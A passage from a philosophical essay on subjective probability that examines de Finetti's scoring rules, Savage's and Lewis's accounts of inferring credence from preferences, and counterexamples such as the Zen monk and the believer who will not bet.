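The penalty still works like a bet, but nobody takes the other side. If Ann raises her forecast from 0.70 to 0.71, her penalty falls by 0.0059 if it rains and rises by 0.0141 if it does not. This is equivalent to paying 0.0141 for a ticket that pays 0.02 if it rains, a price of about 0.705 per unit of prize. Her credence of 0.7 is slightly below that price, so she should refuse. Her forecast is thus like the point at which she would stop buying in a long series of tiny bets, each slightly more expensive than the last. Unlike the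 price she named at the betting bank, this forecast is strictly the best number for her to give, even if she isn't cautious.

### Coherence without an opponent

Since nobody trades with Ann under the penalty scheme, de Finetti needed a definition of coherence that did not involve a Dutch book. On his second definition, a set of forecasts is coherent if no other set would have received a smaller total penalty in every possible outcome.

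Ann's forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain fail this test. Her total penalty is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 if it rains and 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 if it stays dry. If she had stated 0.55 and 0.45 instead, her penalty would have been 0.405 or 0.605, which is 0.005 lower in each case.

We can see why this works by plotting her two forecasts as a point on a graph. Her total penalty is the square of the distance from that point to the truth, which is (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it does not. Both of these points lie on the line where the coordinates add up to 1. If her point is off the line, she can move it straight towards the line and get closer to both.

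If her forecasts add up to 1, no improvement of this kind is possible. By the derivation above, someone whose credences matched those forecasts would have a higher expected penalty with any other pair, so no other pair can have a lower penalty in both cases. The sets of forecasts that pass the second test are therefore the same ones that are safe from a Dutch book, and de Finetti proved that the two definitions are equivalent in general.

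### In what sense naming the number is an act

Both of de Finetti's schemes make stating a probability an act. Each row of the table above is an option Ann can choose, and what she pays depends on her choice and on the weather. The woman deciding whether to eat the mushroom faced the same kind of choice.

Because stating a number is an act, Ann can have reasons for it that are unrelated to rain. Suppose her employer likes confident forecasts and pays her a bonus worth 0.10 for any forecast of 0.9 or more. Her average penalty after the bonus is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 if she states 0.9, and 0.21 if she states 0.7. She should state 0.9, even though her credence in rain is still 0.7.

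The claim that Ann's probability is nothing but her act of naming a number is much stronger, and the derivation counts against it. The derivation contains two quantities, her credence p and the number x she states, and proves that she does best to make them equal. If p were by definition whatever number she stated, there would be nothing to prove, and a scoring rule could not encourage honesty because she could not be dishonest.

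Someone who still wants to define credence by the scheme can define it as a disposition. Ann's credence is then the number she would state if she faced the quadratic penalty and had no bonus or other outside reason to change her answer. On this definition, her 0.9 was a misreport, because without the bonus she would have said 0.7. But the definition no longer identifies her credence with anything she actually did.

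De Finetti resisted a similar identification in statistics. Statisticians often say that a test leads them to "accept" a hypothesis. In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, de Finetti (1951) objected that they are really choosing an action. That action may be the one they would choose if they knew the hypothesis was true, but he insisted that this connection "cannot turn into an identification".

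### Whether de Finetti was defining probability or measuring it

On the usual reading, de Finetti was an operationalist, who defined a person's probability by a betting procedure, and a behaviourist, who thought it consisted only of how she behaves, or would behave, when she has to bet. Several passages support this reading. In 1931 he introduced the banker's price as her probability "by definition". Suppes, in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, quotes a 1937 passage in which de Finetti, using Einstein's treatment of simultaneity as his example, calls a notion "only a word without meaning" until people know how to verify statements that use it. In a book published in 1972, de Finetti wrote that probability "ought to be operationally defined" through experiments on how a person behaves under uncertainty.

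Suppes concludes that no other major figure in the foundations of probability was as deeply committed to pragmatism and operationalism as de Finetti. Gillies also considers the betting scheme in keeping with operationalism.

Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that this reading mistakes a measurement for a definition. He relies mainly on de Finetti's later work, above all *Theory of Probability*, which appeared in English in 1974. There de Finetti says that an operational definition is one "based on a criterion which allows us to measure it". The criterion uses a person's observable decisions to test opinions that others cannot observe directly. This implies that she has the opinions before she makes the decisions.

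De Finetti's worries about betting also suggest that he did not equate an agent's probability with the price she names. He feared that bets would give the wrong result if her utility was not proportional to money, or if she had a reason to hide her real probability from a bookmaker. As Berkovitz notes, following Eriksson and Hájek, these worries make no sense if whatever price she names is her probability by definition. When de Finetti replaced bets with penalties, he gave no sign of thinking that he had changed what "probability" meant, and he seems to have thought that he had found a better way to measure the same thing.

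Berkovitz himself reads de Finetti as an instrumentalist, for whom probabilities are degrees of expectation that people use to cope with uncertainty. These expectations should be coherent, but coherent expectations can still be a poor guide, so a person should also arrive at them by reasoning carefully from all the information she has. On this reading, de Finetti did not need to define probability, as long as people could measure and use it.

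De Finetti's earlier texts also support the view that he was measuring something. In the 1931 essay, he said he wanted to measure the degree of confidence a person feels. He chose betting terms because these "effects", or rather "aspects", of a judgement of probability are easier to measure. Twenty years later, he described the bets a person would accept as a measurement of the degree of belief "felt by a given individual". Ramsey had dismissed feelings as a measure of belief, but de Finetti apparently took the price to measure the feeling.

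Other parts of Berkovitz's case are weaker. He notes that de Finetti gave probabilities only to events that someone could verify, and claims that a betting definition would not explain this restriction. But the definition seems to explain the restriction rather well, because if nobody can ever settle a bet, no price for it is better than any other, so the procedure fails to pick out a number.

Berkovitz also argues that a procedure that defines a quantity cannot also measure it, because it could never give a wrong value, as a measurement can. He considers a compromise in which the bet measures how a person's confidence in one thing compares with her confidence in others, and defines only the numbers assigned to her confidence. He objects that the comparisons might not agree with the numbers, and that if they did determine the numbers, the bet would have nothing left to define.

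The compromise suits the 1931 essay better than Berkovitz allows. De Finetti showed in that essay that comparisons are enough to produce numbers. If someone is exactly as confident of rain as of drawing one of seven winning tickets from a fair lottery of ten, her probability for rain is 7/10. The price could then define what "0.7" means without creating the confidence it describes, much as a temperature scale defines what "20 degrees" means without changing how warm anything is. This also explains why de Finetti could speak of both definition and measurement in the same essay. The compromise fits less well with his 1974 description of a person's probabilities as opinions she already has.

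Any account on which the price measures something that already existed faces a further difficulty. Berkovitz observes that people often have no opinion about an event until someone invites them to bet on it, and they reason their way to a probability only then. If a measurement has to find something that existed before it began, the scheme cannot be measuring anything in these cases. Berkovitz could reply that the person forms her opinion before she names it, so it exists before her answer, though not before the question.

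## Inferring beliefs from preferences as a whole

De Finetti asked for one number about one proposition, but the number Ann names can reflect her feelings about money as well as her opinion about rain. Later theorists started instead from an agent's preferences among all the options she might face, and looked for the probabilities and utilities that jointly explain them. Ramsey had sketched a construction of this kind. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, published the best-known version in 1954.

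### What Savage's theorem assumes and delivers

Savage described decisions in terms of states, consequences and acts. States are the ways the world might turn out, such as rain or dry weather. Consequences are what the agent ends up with, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. "A pound if it rains, nothing if it stays dry" is therefore an act. Savage supposed that the agent has preferences among all such acts, including many that nobody could offer her, and that her preferences meet these main conditions:

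- They put all the acts in a single order, with ties allowed.
- If two acts have the same consequence in some state, that state makes no difference to which of them she prefers. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- If she prefers one consequence to another, she prefers it in every state.
- If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would do so whatever the prize was.

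He added some technical conditions, for example that the agent can divide the states as finely as she likes.

We can infer a person's beliefs from what she prefers to stake a prize on. If Ann would rather win a holiday in the event of rain than in the event of snow, Savage counted her as thinking rain more probable. He treated this link between preference and belief as a definition, as Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. Comparisons with a lottery then give numerical probabilities, as in de Finetti's 1931 essay. If Ann would rather stake the holiday on rain than on 699 tickets out of 1,000, but prefers 701 tickets to rain, her probability for rain is between 0.699 and 0.701.

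Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet his conditions, there is exactly one probability function that, paired with a utility function, ranks all acts by expected utility in her order of preference. The utility function is also unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Proofs of this kind are called representation theorems because they show that an agent's preferences can be represented as those of someone who maximises expected utility.

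The probabilities are unique only because Savage assumed that the agent values acts by the expected-utility rule and that a consequence is worth the same to her in every state. If we drop either assumption, many different sets of credences fit the same preferences.

### Zynda's rescaled credences

In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), Zynda showed what happens without the expected-utility rule. For any agent whose preferences fit a probability function p, we can define a new function b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 for propositions she is certain are false to 10 for propositions she is certain are true. This is not a probability function, and not only because its scale is longer. If two propositions cannot both be true, the b-value of "one or the other" is the sum of their b-values minus 1, whereas probabilities add without the subtraction.

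We can still use b to explain every choice the agent makes, as long as we pair it with a different rule. To value an act, multiply the utility of each outcome by b − 1 and add the results. Since b − 1 is 9p, the total is always nine times the act's expected utility, so the acts stay in the same order. The woman with the mushroom comes out like this:

| | With probabilities | With Zynda's function |
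|---|---|---|
| Belief that it is a paddy straw | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| Belief that it is a death cap | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Value of eating it | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2 | 7.2 × 1 + 1.8 × (−100) = −172.8 |
| Value of leaving it | 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) = −1 | 7.2 × (−1) + 1.8 × (−1) = −9 |

She leaves the mushroom under either description, and no other choice would distinguish the two. So we must assume that she maximises expected utility before we can infer from her preferences that her credences obey the laws of probability.

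One might reply that Zynda has only changed the units, as if giving a mass in grams instead of kilograms, and that 8.2 on one scale and 0.8 on the other represent the same degree of confidence.

This works for 9p + 1, but Meacham and Weisberg observe that any function that keeps propositions in the same order will also fit the agent's preferences, given a suitable rule. Their example is 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 into 0, 3 and 8. On the original scale, the step from 0.5 to 0.8 is three times as large as the step from 0.8 to 0.9. On the new scale, the first step is smaller than the second, at 3 compared with 5. If both scales describe the same state of mind, there is no fact about which step is larger, only about how the propositions are ordered.

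Zynda was willing to accept that only the features common to all the representations are real. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much, because it would no longer make sense to say that Ann is much more confident of rain than of snow, or more confident of rain than her friend is. They point out that hardly anyone would need to think before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but choosing between bets on Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one would take a little longer. The natural explanation is that the first pair of credences are further apart.

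The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants that an agent's real beliefs may differ from the ones in Savage's representation, but suggests that expected utility is still the best explanation of her preferences. This seems right in the mushroom example, where Zynda's rule subtracts 1 from each belief before using it, leaving the original probability multiplied by nine. If a credence is whatever weights outcomes in an agent's choices, both columns of the table describe the same credences. Zynda's argument is more troubling for someone who thinks that a credence is an inner quantity with its own size, because preferences would then not determine that size.

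### When money is worth more if the proposition is true

Now suppose Ann does maximise expected utility. She runs an ice-cream stall, and because rain ruins her takings, an extra pound is worth twice as much to her if it rains as if it stays dry. Her credence in rain is 0.5. What is her betting rate?

Let x be the price of a unit bet on rain. If it rains, she gains 1 − x pounds, which are worth 2(1 − x) to her. If it stays dry, she loses x pounds, which are worth x. The bet is fair when her expected gain is zero:

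0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 0.

This simplifies to 1 − x = x/2, so x = 2/3. Her betting rate is 2/3 although her credence is 1/2.

Observing more of her bets would not reveal the difference. An act that pays her m pounds if it rains and n pounds if it doesn't has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2m + 0.5 × n, or m + n/2. That is 1.5 times (2/3)m + (1/3)n, which is how someone with credence 2/3 would value the act if a pound were worth the same to her in all weathers. The two women therefore rank every act of this kind in the same order. So does a third, who is more confident of rain but has less use for money when it comes:

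| Credence in rain | Value of a pound if it rains | Value of a pound if it stays dry | Betting rate for rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

If we treat sums of money as the consequences, Savage's theorem gives all three women a probability of 2/3, because it assumes that a pound has a constant value. This probability is right for only one of them, even though all three have coherent credences and maximise expected utility.

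Savage's followers usually respond that money is the wrong kind of consequence, and they imagine bets that pay in more abstract goods whose value is the same in every state. Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, rejects this approach. Betting rates, which economists call risk-neutral probabilities, combine what an agent believes with what money is worth to her in different circumstances, and Nau argues that there is no numerical measure of her beliefs apart from her attitudes to money.

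Nau does not think this matters for statistics, decision analysis or economics, and a simple case shows why it might not. Suppose Ann hears a forecast that is twice as likely to be issued when rain is coming as when it isn't. Her credence in rain rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which doubles her odds from 1:1 to 2:1. Her betting rate rises from 2/3 to 4/5, so her betting odds also double, from 2:1 to 4:1. Someone who knew her betting rates but not her credence could work out how she should respond to the forecast, provided the forecast did not change what a pound was worth to her in either weather.

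Those who think beliefs and values can be separated can use Ramsey's method to give a good reply, because the outcomes it compares already include the weather. Suppose that coin tosses have established these values for Ann: 4 for rain with an extra pound, 2 for rain without it, 9 for dry weather with it and 8 for dry weather without it. The extra pound is worth 2 in the rain and 1 otherwise, as before. She should then be indifferent between an outcome she values at 6 and a bet that pays a pound if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Ramsey's formula gives (6 − 8)/(4 − 8) = 0.5, which is her actual credence in rain.

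Bradley argues that a prospect is good or bad only under the conditions in which the agent expects it. If he is right, we should not expect to find Savage's constant goods, but Ramsey's method does not require them.

But the coin tosses would have to decide the weather, which no real experimenter can arrange. Ann can have and report preferences among such options, but she will never have to act on them. Nau therefore seems to be right about the bets people can make. His opponents are right that beliefs can be distinguished from values using a wider set of preferences, many of which the agent could never reveal by choosing.

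### Lewis and the best overall interpretation

An observer who knew Ann well could use more than her bets as evidence. If he knew about the ice-cream stall and that she had just read a forecast of a 50% chance of rain, he would have good reason to think that her credence was 0.5 and that she needed money more on wet days. Interpretationists generalise this, holding that an agent's credences are the ones that figure in the best overall explanation of her behaviour, given her evidence and circumstances.

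The classic statement is Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974). Lewis imagined someone who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how Karl moves, how he would move in other circumstances, and everything that has ever affected his senses. This person starts out knowing nothing about what Karl believes, wants or means, and has to work it out from the physical facts. Lewis was asking how those facts make it true that Karl has certain beliefs and desires, and he used the interpreter to dramatise that question rather than to propose a method for psychologists.

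Lewis listed six principles that a correct interpretation must satisfy as well as it can. Two of them do most of the work for credences:

- The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Of all the things he could do at a given moment, the one he does should have the greatest expected utility by his own lights.
- The Principle of Charity requires his beliefs and desires to be ones that make sense for someone with his history. Roughly, if we had reasoned from his evidence in the way we reason from ours, we should have ended up with similar beliefs.

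Charity helps with the problem of the three women. All three would make the same bets, so we cannot use Rationalization to distinguish them by their bets. But if one of them has seen only a forecast of an even chance, it would be hard to explain why she had a credence of 0.8.

Lewis held that credence is a common-sense notion, not a technical one, even when decision theory is used in this way. He thought decision theory merely organised what everyone already knows about people, and called it "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". He claimed that to have beliefs and desires is to be in states that more or less fit that theory. He left out scientific findings that go beyond common sense because he thought including them would change the subject.

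Karl's statements have no special authority in this procedure. Lewis compared several orders in which the interpreter might proceed. One, which he based on the philosopher Donald Davidson's work, begins with the sentences Karl is disposed to utter. Lewis preferred to begin with all of Karl's behaviour, treating the sounds he makes as bodily movements to be explained like any others. The interpreter then works out Karl's beliefs and desires first, and what his words mean afterwards.

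A stated probability is therefore one more piece of behaviour to explain. If Ann says "50 per cent" and pays £0.66 for a unit bet on rain, the interpreter looks for credences and desires that would explain both. A credence of 0.5, a wish to tell the truth and a greater need for money on wet days would do so. The interpreter would reject the gambler's "50 per cent", because at that credence the hundred bets she bought later would be a bad deal. Lewis expected people's beliefs normally to show in what they are disposed to say, unless they have a reason to deceive or to keep a secret.

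The interpretation may still not yield an exact number. Lewis accepted that when someone's behaviour fits the principles imperfectly, there may be several equally good compromises. He was far more reluctant to accept that two different interpretations could both fit perfectly. He wrote that a proof that they could would show only that philosophers had not yet found all the principles. This is more an expression of confidence than an argument, and cases like Zynda's functions test it.

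### Whether a representation theorem can support this

Meacham and Weisberg make the most thorough attack on the use of these theorems. They begin by pointing out that being able to represent something in a certain way doesn't mean it is actually that way. For example, we can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller. Similarly, a theorem may show that Ann's preferences are those of a possible agent with certain credences without showing that Ann has those credences.

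They illustrate this with a Sherlock Holmes who maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Since the theorem derives credences from preferences alone, it assigns him the credences he had before the blow.

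Closing the gap requires an assumption that connects the theorem's numbers to the agent's state of mind. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the evidence does not support this assumption if it is an empirical claim about people, and that it is uninteresting if it is a matter of definition.

The evidence against the empirical version includes a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais devised. In a common form of it, someone draws one of 100 tickets and first chooses between A and B, then between C and D:

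| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| B | Nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| C | £1 million | £1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | £5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. A and B have the same prize on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D, so Savage's theorem does not apply to people who make the popular choices. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found this pattern reliably in experiments published in 1979. Meacham and Weisberg add everyday examples, such as people who would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer.

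One could claim instead that people's preferences approximately satisfy the conditions. Meacham and Weisberg respond that rival theories, such as the later versions of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, predict people's choices better. One could also limit the claim to what people's credences would be if their preferences were perfectly orderly. But nobody has observed people with such preferences, and their minds might work in many different ways.

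The other option is to define credences as the numbers derived from the theorem. Most people violate Savage's conditions, so under this definition they would have no credences. Anyone who did have them would maximise expected utility by definition, so advising her to do it would be pointless.

Interpretationists can answer much of this by relying less on the theorem. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, observe that the gap between being representable as having certain beliefs and desires and actually having them closes if decision theory is part of what it means to have beliefs and desires, as Lewis thought. Lewis also didn't require people to fit the theory perfectly. On his view, someone who gives the popular answers to Allais's problem can still have credences as long as most of her behaviour makes sense, and we can still criticise her when it doesn't.

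Lewis also had an answer to cases like that of Holmes. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, revised his view so that the best interpretation is the one that works best for an agent's whole kind, such as human beings. He compared a mass-produced calculator in which a certain state of the hardware counts as having a particular number stored in memory. If a defective calculator is in that state, it has that number stored, even if the state no longer has its usual effects. In the same way, if Holmes's brain is in a state that amounts to confidence in the danger to Irene Adler in most people, then he has that confidence, whatever he prefers. (For a language model, it is less obvious what the relevant kind would be.)

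These replies give up some of what made Savage's theorem attractive, which was its promise to derive an exact number for every credence from preferences alone. Lewis thought that when several interpretations are equally good, the agent's attitudes are indeterminate, so his view loses that exactness in such cases. It also makes one person's credences depend partly on how other people's minds work, which Lewis admitted was a compromise. If prospect theory explains human choices better than expected utility does, an interpretationist has to decide whether to adopt it, although Lewis wanted nothing in his theory that went beyond common sense.

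Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think the project fails. They argue that an interpreter who relies on existing theorems will face at least one of three problems: the facts will not single out one interpretation, the theorem will not apply to ordinary people, or the interpreter will need information that a purely physical description of the agent cannot provide. They note that Lewis wrote very little about how to infer preferences from bodily movements. When Karl's hand closes round a cup of tea, the movement does not show whether he prefers tea to coffee or just thinks the other cup is empty.

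Meacham and Weisberg's criticism refutes the view that a representation theorem by itself reveals what people believe. It is a weaker objection to Lewis, whose view is closer to theirs than it first appears. They recommend treating credence as a theoretical notion that grew out of the everyday idea of confidence, and leaving psychologists to discover how credences behave. Lewis began from the same everyday idea, but he didn't think psychology helps determine what "credence" means.

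Representation theorems do not show that a probability constructed from an agent's preferences is her degree of belief. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) therefore wants to start instead with credences that are meant to be close to the truth, and derive from them what she ought to prefer.

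## Credence as a state that need not show in bets

Easwaran's proposal makes sense only if credences are more than a summary of an agent's preferences. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) argued in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* that they are. They rejected attempts to define credences by bets, to measure them by bets, and to analyse them in terms of preferences more generally.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson concentrate on a version of the betting interpretation on which Ann's credences depend on the bets she is disposed to make. This is more plausible than a version on which the bets she actually makes fix her credences, since she would then have no credence in rain on a day when nobody offered her a bet. To refute the dispositional version, a critic needs someone who has a credence but is not disposed to bet in line with it. The standard counterexamples include people with opinions they would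 not show in any bet, and people who would bet for reasons that have little to do with what they believe.

### The monk and the believer who will not gamble

Eriksson and Hájek's best-known case is a Zen Buddhist monk who has credences but no preferences. He looks across a valley at a mountain and is confident that it is Everest and not K2. Since he is indifferent among all things, there is no point in asking him to bet on it. Eriksson and Hájek concluded that if such a monk is conceptually possible, "any account that conceptually ties degrees of belief to preferences is refuted".

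Suppose the monk's credence that he is looking at Everest is 0.9, and that winning or losing a pound has a utility of 0 for him. The expected utility of any bet on Everest is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0, the same as the utility of declining it. It would still be 0 if his credence were 0.2. He is indifferent to the bet whether it costs £0.05 or £0.90, so his credence can't be inferred from his attitude to bets.

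Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, thinks a complete lack of preferences is conceivable, but he argues that the objection survives even if every monk prefers some things to others. Someone can have plenty of preferences that still fit more than one set of credences. Suppose all we know of a climber's preferences is that she would rather stake a prize on Everest than on K2. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 would explain this, and so would 0.6 and 0.4. Theorists exclude such cases only by assuming that the agent has preferences among an enormous range of options, and Elliott notes that these assumptions are widely thought to be the least plausible in their theorems.

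Williamson's believer is a different case because she is far from indifferent. She won't bet because she is confident that gamblers go to hell. The betting interpretation implies that she has no such opinion, since she has no betting rate, even though that opinion explains why she has none.

But her scruples don't stop her from acting on her opinions in other ways. She takes an umbrella when she thinks it will rain, and if she were Ramsey's traveller, she would walk half a mile to check that she was on the right road. So she is a counterexample to defining credence by wagers, but not to Ramsey's broader account, on which going to the station is a kind of bet. The monk is a problem for both, because he has no reason to take an umbrella or to care which road he is on.

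### People whose bets misrepresent their opinions

A person's opinion and her attitude to betting both affect the odds she accepts, and Ramsey compared the difficulty of measuring her opinion from her bets to that of separating two forces that act together.

Suppose Ann's credence in rain is 0.7, but losing a pound bothers her twice as much as winning one pleases her. If x is the most she would pay for a unit bet on rain, then

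0.7(1 − x) − 0.3 × 2x = 0,

so x is about 0.54. If y is the least she would accept for selling the same bet, then

0.3y − 0.7 × 2(1 − y) = 0,

so y is about 0.82. There is no price at which she would both buy and sell, and so she has no betting rate. An observer might try splitting the difference, but the midpoint is 0.68, which is close to her credence without being equal to it.

Someone who loves gambling has the opposite problem. Suppose Bea also has credence 0.7 in rain, and the excitement of having money on the outcome is worth £0.10 to her whichever side she takes. She would pay up to £0.80 for a unit bet and would sell one for as little as £0.60. She is willing to take either side at any price in between, so all of those prices are fair by the definition, and she has a range of betting rates.

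People can also bet strategically, as the gambler did when she sold a bet cheaply to mislead her rivals. Ramsey's example was someone who wants "to make a book". Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets on a two-horse race, and each ticket pays £1 if its horse wins. She sells a hundred tickets on the first horse at £0.62 and a hundred on the second at £0.43. She takes £105, pays out £100 whichever horse wins, and keeps £5. She chose those prices because of what her customers would pay, and she would make the same £5 whether her credence in the first horse was 0.3 or 0.9.

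Henry Kyburg, an American philosopher of probability, pointed out in *Subjective Probability* (1978) that people's bets can also be more consistent than their opinions. Suppose Ann's credences are 0.6 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't. Considered separately, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains looks fair to her at £0.60, and a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't looks fair at £0.50. But if someone offers her both together, she can see that she would pay £1.10 for a certain £1, and she will refuse. Refusing takes only arithmetic and doesn't change her credences, which still add up to 1.1.

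De Finetti's banker cannot refuse bets, but before she posts her prices for a proposition and its negation, she can make sure they sum to 1, as 0.55 and 0.45 do. For Kyburg, the Dutch book argument is a good reason to post prices that obey the laws of probability, but it does not follow that a person's degrees of belief must obey them too. His criticism assumes that the banker's prices can differ from her degrees of belief, which defenders of the betting interpretation have to deny or explain away.

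### Idealised agents and small stakes

One response is that decision theory is about ideal agents, who have no scruples, thrills or quirks about losses. An agent's credences would then be the betting rates of an idealised version of herself. This works for Ann, who dislikes losses, and Bea, who loves excitement, because we can imagine each caring only about the payoff.

The religious believer is harder to idealise. To make her willing to bet, we must remove either her credence that bettors go to hell or her aversion to hell. If that credence is the one we want to measure, we can't remove it. If we remove the aversion, we get a woman who doesn't mind being damned, and it is no longer obvious why we could infer the original woman's opinions from her bets. We could stipulate that her credences stay the same, but then we need to know what a credence is before we can describe the idealisation.

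Rabinowicz and Eriksson make a general version of this criticism. An ingenious philosopher may be able to construct hypothetical betting rates that equal a person's credences, but only by using a prior understanding of credence to decide which hypothetical bets count. They add that theorists originally turned to bets because bets are observable, and nobody can observe an agent who exists only in a theory.

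*Probabilism*, a textbook chapter, describes a more modest view, on which ascribing credences to someone means, perhaps only in part, that she is or ought to be disposed to make certain choices. The word "ought" allows the view to cover people who choose badly by their own standards. It does not cover the believer, who is right to refuse bets given what she thinks will happen to her, or the monk, who wants nothing and so has nothing he ought to choose. The words "in part" help more, but anyone who adds them concedes that having a credence may involve something besides a disposition to choose.

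Defenders can also keep real agents and restrict the stakes. Small stakes are a good remedy for the effect of wealth, but they make other distortions worse. Suppose a woman with credence 0.7 in rain has savings of £200, and that the utility of money to her is its logarithm, as Bernoulli proposed. Compare her with Bea, who values every pound equally but enjoys the excitement:

| Prize if it rains | Most the woman with £200 would pay | Most Bea would pay |
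|---|---|---|
| £1 | £0.70 | £0.80 |
| £100 | £64 | £70.10 |

The £1 bet measures the saver's credence correctly, and the £100 bet measures Bea's almost correctly, but no single stake would work for someone with both traits. Someone who minds losses twice as much as gains would have the same gap between her buying and selling prices at any stake. The believer will not bet even a penny. Small stakes even help the strategic gambler, who lost only £0.30 in expectation on the bet that misled her rivals.

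### Forcing a choice

De Finetti required his banker to trade, and a defender could similarly say that Ann's credences show in what she would do if she had to bet. The most effective version is the lottery comparison, in which she must choose between getting a pound if it rains and getting a pound if a winning ticket is drawn. She can't lose money with either option, so her dislike of losses is irrelevant, and both offer some excitement if she enjoys it.

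This method may even work for the religious believer, provided she thinks God forgives people who gamble under duress. If she doesn't, she expects to be damned, so a pound may seem worthless to her either way. The monk will not resist being made to choose, but he has no reason to prefer either option, so his choice reveals nothing about his degree of belief.

Forcing a choice doesn't make people honest either. If her rivals are watching, the gambler will choose whatever misleads them. We therefore have to add the conditions that nobody is watching and that she has nothing else to gain from seeming to hold a different opinion. It is hard to see how to complete this list without saying that the choice must depend only on how likely she thinks the two outcomes are. Forcing someone to bet could also change her opinion.

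Even so, the reply deals with most of the agents who bet for the wrong reasons, but it no longer identifies credence with a disposition to bet in ordinary circumstances. When left alone, the believer is disposed to refuse every bet, and the defender has to explain why the believer's choices under threat would be a better guide to her opinions.

### Bets as measurements

Richard Jeffrey gave a simpler answer, that betting rates measure credences but are distinct from them. He knew that they sometimes measure badly, as other instruments do. Rabinowicz and Eriksson give his comparison with thermometers, which can be perfectly reliable but only within a certain range. A mercury thermometer is useless below about −39°C, where mercury freezes, but the air still has a temperature. Similarly, the monk and the believer can have credences that bets cannot measure.

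On this view, the counterexamples only show where the method stops working, and none of them refutes it. Williamson similarly says that betting behaviour may be at least a moderately good guide to credence for more or less rational people who are willing to bet.

But anyone who holds the measurement view has to accept Eriksson and Hájek's main point. If bets can measure credences well or badly, credences are something other than bets, and we still have to say what. We can tell that a frozen thermometer is wrong because temperature has many other effects and we can measure it in other ways. Similarly, to recognise that Bea's bets are misleading, we need other evidence of her opinion, such as the forecast she has just read. Rabinowicz and Eriksson also doubt the comparison itself, because offering a bet can disturb an agent's opinion on almost any subject.

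The measurement view also weakens the Dutch book argument. Suppose someone would pay up to £0.60 for a bet that pays £1 if it rains, and up to £0.50 for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If those prices are her credences by definition, her credences violate the probability axioms. But if the prices only measure her credences, she may have credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, and be willing to pay £0.05 extra for each bet because she enjoys betting. In that case, she would pay £1.10 for a certain £1 even though her credences are coherent.

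### What the monk would do if he wanted something

Elliott agrees that the monk refutes any account on which a person's present preferences determine her credences, but he doubts that Ramsey or Savage held such an account. Ramsey treated beliefs as causes of preferences, and his procedure requires a subject who prefers some things to others, so it never applied to the monk. Savage offered his conditions as a description of an ideally rational person and recognised that people who violate them still have credences.

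Elliott imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, to see what else could distinguish one monk's credences from another's. Neither wants anything. They have led similar lives and seen the same evidence, but their credences differ slightly. Lewis's principles give no basis for assigning them different credences. No act makes more sense for Zee than for Zed, and new evidence would not change this as long as neither wanted anything. Charity does not help because they have the same history.

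Elliott proposes that we keep two people's beliefs fixed and ask what they would prefer if they had different desires. Suppose Zee's credence that the mountain is Everest is 0.9 and Zed's is 0.8, and that both come to value a pot of tea at 1, a single cup at 0.9 and no tea at 0. Each can choose between a cup for certain and a bet that pays a pot if the mountain is Everest and nothing if it isn't. The bet is worth 0.9 to Zee, who is indifferent, but only 0.8 to Zed, who takes the cup. Whenever two sets of credences differ about some proposition, we can find desires that would reveal the difference in this way.

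Elliott develops the idea with a robot called Robo, whose makers designed it to follow a decision theory much like expected utility theory. Its head contains two compartments, marked "bel" and "des", each of which can be in many states. Different combinations of states often produce the same preferences, so an observer cannot infer Robo's credences from its current preferences alone. But she can work out what Robo would prefer if the "bel" compartment stayed as it is and the "des" compartment went through all its possible states. Together, these preferences fit only one set of credences, which Elliott takes to be what the "bel" state represents.

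Robo's makers guaranteed that its states would match the theory. Elliott admits that human brains are messier, and that we should expect at most to find states in them that fit the theory closely enough. Perhaps, too, no part of a person's brain holds her beliefs in a way that could stay fixed while all her desires changed.

Despite these difficulties, Elliott seems to have shown that Eriksson and Hájek's conclusion was too sweeping. An account can tie credences to preferences and allow for the monk, as long as it includes preferences the monk would have if he wanted something. But Elliott's account is very different from the betting interpretation. On his view too, the monk's confidence is an inner state that makes no difference to any bet the monk is now disposed to accept.

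### Credence as a basic concept

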